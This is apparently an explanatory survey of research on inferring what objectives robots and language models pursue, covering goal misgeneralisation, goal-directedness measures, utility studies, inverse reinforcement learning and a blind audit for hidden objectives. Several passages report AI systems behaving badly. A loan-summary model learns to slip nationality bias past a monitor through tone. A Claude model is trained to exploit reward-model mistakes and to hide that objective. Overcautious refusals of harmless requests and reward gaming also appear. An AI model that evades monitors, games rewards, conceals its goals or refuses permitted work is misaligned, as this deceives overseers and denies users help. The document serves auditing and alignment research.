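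Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from being pushed. Suppose the robot's objective space includes the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people. Someone pushes the arm away from their body, which also lowers the cup a little. If the robot treats every push as evidence about the objectives it knows, it will conclude that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

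Their remedy relies on the fact that people don't waste effort. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push straight down. So the robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the height by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, one for each of the arm's seven joints. A high β̂ means that the person pushed efficiently. If the squared size of the push is 10 and the smallest possible is 9, β̂ is 3.5. If the smallest possible is 1, β̂ is only 0.39, and the person probably wanted something else. The robot then changes its objective in proportion to the probability that the push concerned something in its model.

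To find out what values of β̂ to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the robot's arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They analysed the same pushes several times, each time with a different set of features in the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting. When it didn't, the pushes still changed the values of the features it did include, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that nobody meant to teach it.

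In a second study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's objective space included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The experimenters showed participants the movement to teach, so that everyone had the same goal. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β̂ ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one that treated every push as reliable. When the feature was present, the two did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β̂. They didn't find it significantly better at understanding what they wanted, as one would expect, since the estimate can show that a feature is missing but not which one.

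### When the misfit stays hidden

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations. The robot considered 19 objectives, each a different weighting of efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It paired each objective with nine levels of confidence (the inverse of temperature), from 0.01 to 100, and used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the pairs together. Since larger rewards and higher confidence have the same effect on behaviour, the experimenters gave every objective the same overall size, so that low confidence could only mean a poor fit.

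Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, which the robot's model included, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model left out, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all 19 objectives, at the lowest levels of confidence.

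The method failed when the participants started in a different position, although the arm's start and end points stayed the same. They were again protecting their bodies, but some of their movements also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from those movements, with high confidence, that the objective was to avoid the laptop. A missing objective is hard to detect when a listed one leads to the same behaviour, as A did for the robot bound for C. Other participants took a path that ignored the laptop, so the robot's confidence remained low when it considered all 12 demonstrations together.

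Low confidence can also be a false alarm, occurring even when the right objective is on the robot's list. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best demonstration lowers the cup to the table immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt at the objective. All 12 demonstrations together were enough for the robot to identify the objective.

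Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a wrong objective space from a wrong behavioural model. In both cases, the system seems more random than it is. An observer of an AI system can partly address this by running the system repeatedly from the same starting point. Suppose the best candidate objective fits only at a temperature that makes the robot equally likely to turn either way. If the robot makes the same turn in 990 runs out of 1,000, randomness does not explain the poor fit. The observer still has to find out whether the objective space or the behavioural model is wrong.

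The test based on effort is harder to apply to software agents. Pushing something tires a person's arm, but a roundabout action may take a software agent no extra effort, so an observer can infer little about the agent's objective from its inefficiency.

### Objectives written in language

Enlarging the objective space to fix a missing objective can still leave out what a person wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft whose objective space contains more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It can help people build houses it never saw in training. But every one of those goals is a structure to build, so they don't include a player's wish to finish quickly or to do the roof alone.

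Language can express all of these. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) represents a person's goals as a changing set of sentences. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes goals, removes those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs, as in a tournament. People can read the resulting list, unlike a table of 400 rewards.

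The weak point is generating the candidates. Language can express the true objective, but the tournament can't select it unless it has been proposed. Ma and colleagues tested the tournament on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included rewordings of the right answer, it chose one every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament's score fell to 33%, no better than the other methods.

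Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a simulated kitchen to measure how much less efficient help becomes when the helper has no list of possible goals. A simulated cook states a preference, such as something sweet for breakfast, and starts on one of 30 recipes. Their system, BALI, uses a language model to infer the dish from the cook's words and actions, plans a few steps ahead and helps. The table gives the average number of unnecessary steps over 967 trials, with and without access to the list of recipes.

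| Method | Recipes unknown | Recipes known |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model choosing each step | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Ma and colleagues' method, using words only | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Every method did worse without the list. The actions-only method's performance fell most, partly because it could also use stored ways to cook the recipes when they were known. Combining words and actions recovered much of the loss, though BALI's advantage over the word-based methods also comes partly from planning ahead. The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the behavioural model is wrong as well. BALI was also slow, taking 12 to 14 seconds per step on a real robot.

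An open-ended hypothesis space also makes misfit harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that in an expressive space some hypothesis may always explain the data reasonably well, so the observer needs many varied observations to expose a wrong one. An extreme example is the objective "do whatever this system does", which is easy to write in English and fits any behaviour. When a language model judges how well an action suits a goal, its judgements replace the Boltzmann formula, so the observer still relies on a behavioural model, but one that nobody has written down. Ghose and colleagues list the variability and opacity of such judgements among their system's limitations.

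An AI system's true objective may be one that few people would propose. A language model asked to infer a delivery robot's objective will probably suggest reaching the address on the parcel. "Go to the blue door" is just as easy to write, but the observer has little reason to think of it until a customer has a green door.

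## When the objective itself is unsettled

Every method described so far assumes that there is an objective behind a system's behaviour. For the delivery robot, this assumption could be wrong, or hard for an observer to check, in several ways.

The robot's objective may be *hidden*, as it was when the robot was heading to customer C but every turn it had taken so far also fit a route to customer A.

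An objective may be *vague*. A robot's objective might be to take parcels to "the front door", which determines where it goes at nearly every house. At a house with two front doors, it will stop at one of them, but perhaps only because that one was nearer. If nothing in the robot makes either door count as the front one, there is no answer to which door it was trying to reach.

The objective may be *inconsistent*. The robot puts speed before care when the order says "parcel" but reverses that priority when it says "package". Each choice fits some objective, but no objective that ignores the wording fits both.

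The robot may also have no objective. It might only replay a list of turns recorded from a human courier, and would drive to the same address even if the customer had moved away.

Further observation can uncover a hidden objective. In the other cases, it can at best show that the system has no single definite objective, and most inference methods will return one anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes a different problem, in which a system may well have a true objective but observers cannot identify it from behaviour.

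### How training leaves the matter open

Goal misgeneralisation is the skilful pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as reaching the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

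The network was the same before and after the coin moved, so the test revealed a response that was already fixed. But "go right" is only one description of the objective behind that response. The agent may have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or for whatever part of the level it had not yet crossed. A new level could distinguish between these objectives, but would leave finer distinctions open. The same difficulty arises with the spheres and shields in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

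In language models, behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal may be only a habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise.

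An observer could conclude that the model aims to favour some nationalities without getting caught, but it may equally have picked up a reflex of using a harsher tone for certain applicants, with no plan behind it. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex, because the training environment was so narrow, but think that only further investigation could tell. They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A similar test for the loan model would be to tell it that nobody is monitoring the summaries. A model that was concealing something could then stop concealing it, while one with a habit would carry on as before.

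### Having a goal as being predictable

One response is to deny that there is any deeper fact about goals for such tests to uncover. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. He called this the *intentional stance*. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of it, on which a system has a belief or goal to the extent that attributing it yields good predictions. On this view, a chess program wants to win because people can predict its moves by assuming that it does.

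The view allows for vagueness. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. They might believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. Several of these beliefs predict the same behaviour, and there may be no further fact about which one the person holds.

The intentional stance works well for animals because people have a fair idea of what animals want and can infer their beliefs from their behavior. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. A change of context easily alters its beliefs, and it may treat the description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. In a plain conversation it also only talks, so an observer cannot see whether its actions contradict its words.

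MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and moves one way or the other. The measure takes a candidate objective, here getting the cheese, and compares two predictions of the mouse's moves. One comes from a Boltzmann-rational planner with that objective, the other from a coin toss. With n possible actions, the score is

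max over β of E[ln P_β(action)] − ln(1/n).

Here P_β is the probability that the planner gives to the mouse's action, and β is the inverse temperature that best predicts the mouse's behavior. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score for "get the cheese" |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
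| Half the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The table is symmetrical because β may be negative. A mouse that always flees the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the cheese-avoiding mouse a negative score instead. Multiplying the objective by a constant doesn't change the score, and no system can score above zero for an outcome it can't affect.

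The measure also shows what went wrong in CoinRun. Suppose the cheese is always on the left, and the mouse always goes left. "Get the cheese" and "go left" then both score 0.69. If the cheese now appears on either side at random and the mouse still goes left, "go left" still scores 0.69, but "get the cheese" falls to 0. The mouse behaves the same way in both settings, but the measure can distinguish the two goals only in the second. MacDermott and colleagues accept this limitation. They suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour when the environment changes, and leave the idea for later work.

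When the objective is unknown, the method is to search a set of candidates for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and used an optimal policy for each size. The score for the true objective fell, because an easier goal makes success weaker evidence of trying, but the score for the best-fitting objective stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so an objective that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true one. A search for the most predictive objective can thus return one that is narrower than the agent's own.

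### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are puzzles about the formula in MacDermott and colleagues' measure. For example, in a grid without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. The measure gives both a score of zero, which is reasonable if zero means no evidence either way.

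Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not settle for cheese tomorrow. Experimenters can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese or delaying it, but every description of a goal can be made more precise, and each added detail creates a new pair of goals to tell apart. Goals are even harder to infer when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one turns away, the other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about that judgement in turn, so the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

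They conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, not an underlying property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. Their measure depends heavily on which variables the observer considers, and any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for the objective of taking exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces.

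But a quantity that depends on a choice of framework can still be objective once someone has made the choice. Two people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed, and two people who agree on the environment, the variables and the candidate objectives will compute the same score for the mouse. The comparison has a limit, since physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nothing converts a score for "get the cheese" into a score for "find something yellow". Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if people state the assumptions. They would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, which requires no claim about goals.

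Other researchers look for goals inside the system. On this view, an internal state that causes the behaviour makes the attribution of a goal true, so two systems could behave alike and have different goals. One example of such a goal is Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-objective, an objective represented inside a system that searches for ways to achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe an attempt by Xu and Rivera to measure goal-directedness from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to distinguish networks that had learned from sparse feedback from those that had learned from dense feedback. They assumed that sparse feedback makes a network goal-directed.

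Rajcic and Søgaard argue against this approach on the grounds that different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, in a world where only cheese is yellow, a mouse that searches for something yellow is in a sense looking for cheese without representing it. They also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity in mice that tracked their progress through a task, so an animal may not need to represent its goal explicitly to reach it.

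Their own experiment is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But it was given only the raw weights, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Studying the activations, or how the parts of the network work together, might still have revealed the task.

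### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of evidence to study one system, OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B. They had it move through grids towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and chose one step at a time. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. On this evidence, the objective "reach the goal square" predicts the model's behaviour well.

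The experimenters then added a key. In one version, the agent needed the key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run. In another, they removed the door but left the key, which now served no purpose. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

Both figures need context. On average, 97.2% of the agent's moves were optimal, so the 75% is a share of a small number of mistakes. Many mistakes will also lead towards the key by accident if it lies in the opposite direction from the goal. A third version, which offered two equally short routes, one of them passing a useless key, helps with this problem. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference for keys, and no other reason to prefer one side, would have done so in about half. The agent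 succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% in identical grids without one.

What is the agent after? An observer could defend several answers, and they make different predictions.

| Possible account | Why the agent goes to the key | A test |
|---|---|---|
| It wants only to reach the goal, but sometimes believes that a door is in the way | It thinks it needs the key | State in the prompt that there is no door |
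| It wants to reach the goal and also likes to collect keys | The key is worth a short detour | Lengthen the detour and see whether it gives up |
| It wants to do what the writer of the prompt has in mind | The prompt explains what keys are, which suggests that they matter | Tell it to ignore the key |
| It wants to play the level as people usually play such games | Players pick up keys | Replace the key with another object that players usually collect |
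| It has no goal concerning the key | The word "key" pulls its choices off course | Give the key a meaningless name |

The agent left the key behind in 83% of the runs without a door, so "collect the key above all" is not a serious candidate. Arghal and colleagues lean towards something like the last two accounts. They conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations from training, where keys usually mean progress in a game. This resembles goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, except that the agent is told the right goal and nearly always reaches it.

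The table's accounts also differ in whether they attribute the detours to the agent's beliefs, its objective or its planner. If the agent believes there is a door, it has a definite objective and a false belief. If it values keys, its objective is a mixture. If the word merely distracts it, "reach the goal square" may be its whole objective, and the detours are planning errors. Different accounts could be true of different runs.

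### What the internals added

To find out what the agent believed, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations. Given a cell's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better type of probe was correct about 70% of the time. Its maps were blurred but usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions.

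The experimenters then checked the agent's moves against these maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure probably overstates the case, because only four moves are possible and often two are optimal. A mistaken move therefore has a fair chance of being optimal on any wrong map, including one that is wrong because the probe misread the model.

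None of this explains why the agent was drawn to the key. The probes had no category for keys, so they could not show whether the agent represented a key as something it needed. The experimenters also gained little control over the agent by editing its activations. Copying in activations from a run with a different grid changed the agent's choices only when the experimenters did it at every layer at once.

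Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a grid where the agent did need the key. Before the model began to reason, their probe detected without error whether the agent was carrying the key. They also used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the agent valued each state. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of its moves in new states before it had reasoned and 45.2% after. Guessing among the four possible moves would predict 25%. On Dennett's view, the case for calling something a system's objective is weak if it predicts fewer than half of the system's moves, although a better method of inference might find an objective that predicts more.

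The same study found that a model can contain information without acting on it. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. When the experimenters pushed its activations in a direction associated with a particular move, it switched to that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as for a random direction. The written reasoning had far more influence. Adding one sentence that said the second-favourite move was correct changed the choice every time the model's confidence was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95%.

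This is a reason to read the agent's reasoning on the runs where it goes for the useless key, though even that might not settle the matter. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing halfway through its reasoning. When a decision also appeared in the text, it usually came several hundred tokens later, so the reasons written next to a decision may not be what produced it.

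### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In grid navigation, someone else sets the task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have preferences of their own about the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the option labelled "A" would count as indifferent.

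To each model's choices they fitted a utility function with some randomness. Every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time.

The larger the model, the better this function predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held back from the fitting. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a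 fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The models had some preferences that no developer is likely to have intended. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many comparisons that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

Later studies question how far the coherence extends. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy and that real values should carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They had models choose between the versions on each of 100 ladders and 30 other statements,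 and checked whether the model chose the ladder's outcome at least as often at every step up. On average across 16 set-ups, this held for only 59.5% of the ladder-statement pairs. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

Larger models did not do consistently better. Without reasoning, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting them reason first raised the scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

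The test is both too strict and too lenient. It counts one small dip in seven steps as a failure, although most of the curves rose overall. It counts a flat curve as a success, so a model that completely ignored the improvements would score 100%. The model with the highest score, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had notably flat curves. The size of the failure is therefore uncertain. But a model does not have fully consistent preferences if it can identify the better of two outcomes and still chooses that outcome over a third less often than it chooses the worse one.

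Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may have several preference orderings, each internally consistent, and switch between them from answer to answer. Suppose a model uses three orderings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. Voting theorists have long known that majority preferences can form this kind of cycle.

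In one study, seven open models compared jokes, people in a moral dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one cycle, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The study's statistical test uses a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then the rate at which A beats C should be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Nearly all the sets of choices broke this rule more than a single noisy ordering would predict.

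That does not refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, because the model gives each outcome its own variance and so can break the rule too. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 10 for A and 0.1 for the others, B beats C almost every time but A beats C only 58% of the time. However, the model can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

Several orderings need not mean several sets of values either. Chawla and colleagues estimate that one small model, OLMo 3 7B, used the equivalent of nearly five orderings when it compared the populations of American cities, a question with one right answer. Those orderings probably reflect patchy knowledge. The studies also conflict less than they seem to, because the outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study differ enormously, while two strangers in a moral dilemma differ in a few traits. A model could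 rank those outcomes reliably and have no settled order for the strangers, as we would expect if its objective were vague.

### Changes of wording and of purpose

Preferences may also change with the way someone asks. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models' judgements depend on the wording of a question, the order of the options and even their labels. A classic psychology test describes the same medical programme either by the people it saves or by those it fails to save, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes similar changes of framing among its tests of language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being coherent about what is at stake in a choice from being unaffected by features that should not matter. A model can have the first quality without the second. Wording does not fully explain the inconsistencies that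 Chawla and colleagues found, which remained significant when they kept both the wording and the order of the options fixed.

A user would want a model's objective to depend partly on the prompt. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what a person would say to a friend about something like a bad cake. They fitted a formula with separate weights for being informative, being kind, and appearing to be one or the other. Telling a model to be informative or kind moved its weights in the expected direction, and further than the same instruction moved people's. An observer who ignored the instructions would call these weights inconsistent, but one who took them into account might find a stable objective, such as being as frank as the user asks. It therefore matters whether a change in the prompt gave the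 model a reason to act differently, as an instruction does, or was irrelevant, like a change in the order of the options.

An AI observer can add inconsistencies of its own. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to put monetary values on other people's preferences. If someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, £10 should be the fair price for exchanging them. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. Such an observer could report that a person's objective is unsettled when the inconsistency is only in its own estimates.

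Even a coherent set of stated preferences may not direct what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first replicated the earlier result, with a fitted utility function predicting 94.4% of held-out choices in seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese, promising that the best entry would earn funding for some outcome. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

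The models could have done better work, since judges preferred their essays 76.8% of the time when the experimenters simply urged them to make an effort. Consequences also had some effect, as the work got worse when success would fund something plainly harmful. One possible explanation for these results is that a promise in a prompt is hardly credible, and another is that a conscientious writer does the same work whoever benefits. Under either explanation, the models were not writing to satisfy their preferences. An observer who inferred the models' objectives from their choices, and used them to predict which of two essays the judges would prefer, would have done no better than chance.

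## What happens when AI models are investigated for their objectives

Researchers can score an inference about a model's objective only if they already know the objective. Nobody knows the objective of a model that a company has trained for ordinary use, so in most experiments researchers first train a model towards an objective they have chosen. An observer then studies the model, and the researchers compare the observer's answer with the chosen objective.

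### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) planted an aversion to toxic text, such as insults and obscenities, in two small language models. The models had 70 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to shape a chatbot's behaviour. In RLHF, a second network, the *reward model*, imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's outputs, and the chatbot learns to produce outputs that score well. Here a toxicity classifier served as the reward model and gave less toxic outputs higher scores.

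They then tried to recover this reward from the outputs, using a maximum margin method. The original model turned each output o into a list of numbers h(o), and the inferred reward was a weighted sum of them:

R(o) = w · h(o) + b.

The algorithm could change only the weights w and the constant b. It adjusted them until non-toxic outputs from the trained model scored well above toxic outputs from the original one. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward distinguished toxic sentences from non-toxic ones with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

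The experimenters helped the algorithm considerably by training it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, which in effect revealed what the objective was about. For a model whose objective is unknown, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, but an auditor would first have to guess that property. The recovered rewards also agreed with the human labels slightly better than the true reward did, so a reward function can score well on this test without being the one used to train the model.

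Training a fresh model on the recovered reward is a stricter test. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.4% before reward training, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. Training on the true reward had barely changed its behaviour, so there was little for the recovered reward to reproduce.

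The experimenters also found the ambiguity that the theorems predict. They saved the inferred reward after each of 60 passes through the data, and eight of these versions performed similarly well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it doesn't help an auditor find out which one the model acts on.

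Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept track of all the candidates, using Bayesian updating to infer a probability distribution over the weights. For each prompt they took one output, o⁺, from a detoxified model and another, o⁻, from the same model before detoxification. They assumed that the objective favours o⁺ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))),

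which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with α as the inverse temperature. The reward was again a weighted sum of features that the experimenters had fixed in advance. Their models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The inferred reward ranked the detoxified model's output higher in 75.2% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. When they planted helpfulness instead, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Guessing would give 50%.

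Bou and colleagues added the data in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed with each. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The narrowing is weaker evidence than these training results, because Bayes' rule usually narrows a distribution as data come in, even if the truth lies outside it. This happened with the robot whose customer was missing from the observer's list. Accuracy on pairs also hardly changed as the distribution narrowed, going from 76.0% after one round to 75.2% after five.

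The method can also show an auditor where not to trust the inferred reward. One experiment inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the distribution showed more uncertainty about the outputs. Given one output from a prompt with the keywords and one from a prompt without them, this uncertainty identified which was which 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for a toxicity classifier.

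A weighted sum of fixed features is a severe restriction, as Bou and colleagues acknowledge. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, replaced it with a neural network and studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They assume that RLHF multiplies the original probability of each response by the exponential of its reward:

π_trained(response) ∝ π_original(response) × exp(R / β).

Here β measures how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If training makes one response four times as likely and leaves another as likely as before, the first response's reward must be higher than the second's by β ln 4, or about 1.39β. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible response, so Beigi and colleagues trained the reward network on sets of five responses, one from the trained model and four from the original. The network learned to give the trained model's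 response the highest score.

The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 for five reward models. New models trained on the recovered rewards behaved almost like the originals. GPT-4 chose the new model's answer over the original's 45.8% to 49.2% of the time.

To find out what the recovered reward responds to, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes another network's activations as a combination of a few features that people can try to interpret. In a model whose training favoured long answers, 22 features stood out, including some for restating a point and for adding needless caveats. In an overcautious model, penalising the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method finds suspicious features using 100 to 500 examples that someone has already labelled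 as gaming the reward, so it can explain a known fault but is poorly suited to finding an unexpected one.

All three studies compare a trained model with its earlier self, so they recover what training changed and would miss an objective that the model already had. They also check the recovered reward against the specified objective, which is the reward used in training. A model might pursue a different objective that agreed with that reward on all the prompts, as "go to the blue door" agreed with "go to the address on the parcel". The recovered reward would then match the specified one just as well, and the experimenters would count this as a success.

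### A blind audit

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which the observers did not know what kind of objective to look for. The experimenters invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that reward models make these mistakes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

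The model also exploited the other five. The only thing connecting chocolate in an omelette with the other behaviours is that the model had been told reward models score them all highly. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain the other five. The model was at first willing to admit this objective, but the experimenters trained it not to.

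Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. They knew something was wrong with it, but not what. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that could search the model's training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could not, failed.

In conversation, the model gave many odd responses and innocent explanations for them. For example, it put chocolate in a sushi recipe, with the explanation that this added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When the auditors wrote the first words of an answer for it, it sometimes continued with a statement that it should not mention reward models. The decisive evidence was a small set of training documents that described the 52 mistakes.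 Once a team found these documents, it could read the full list or ask the model about it.

In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active, and followed one of them to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar to that sentence worked equally well, without looking inside the model.

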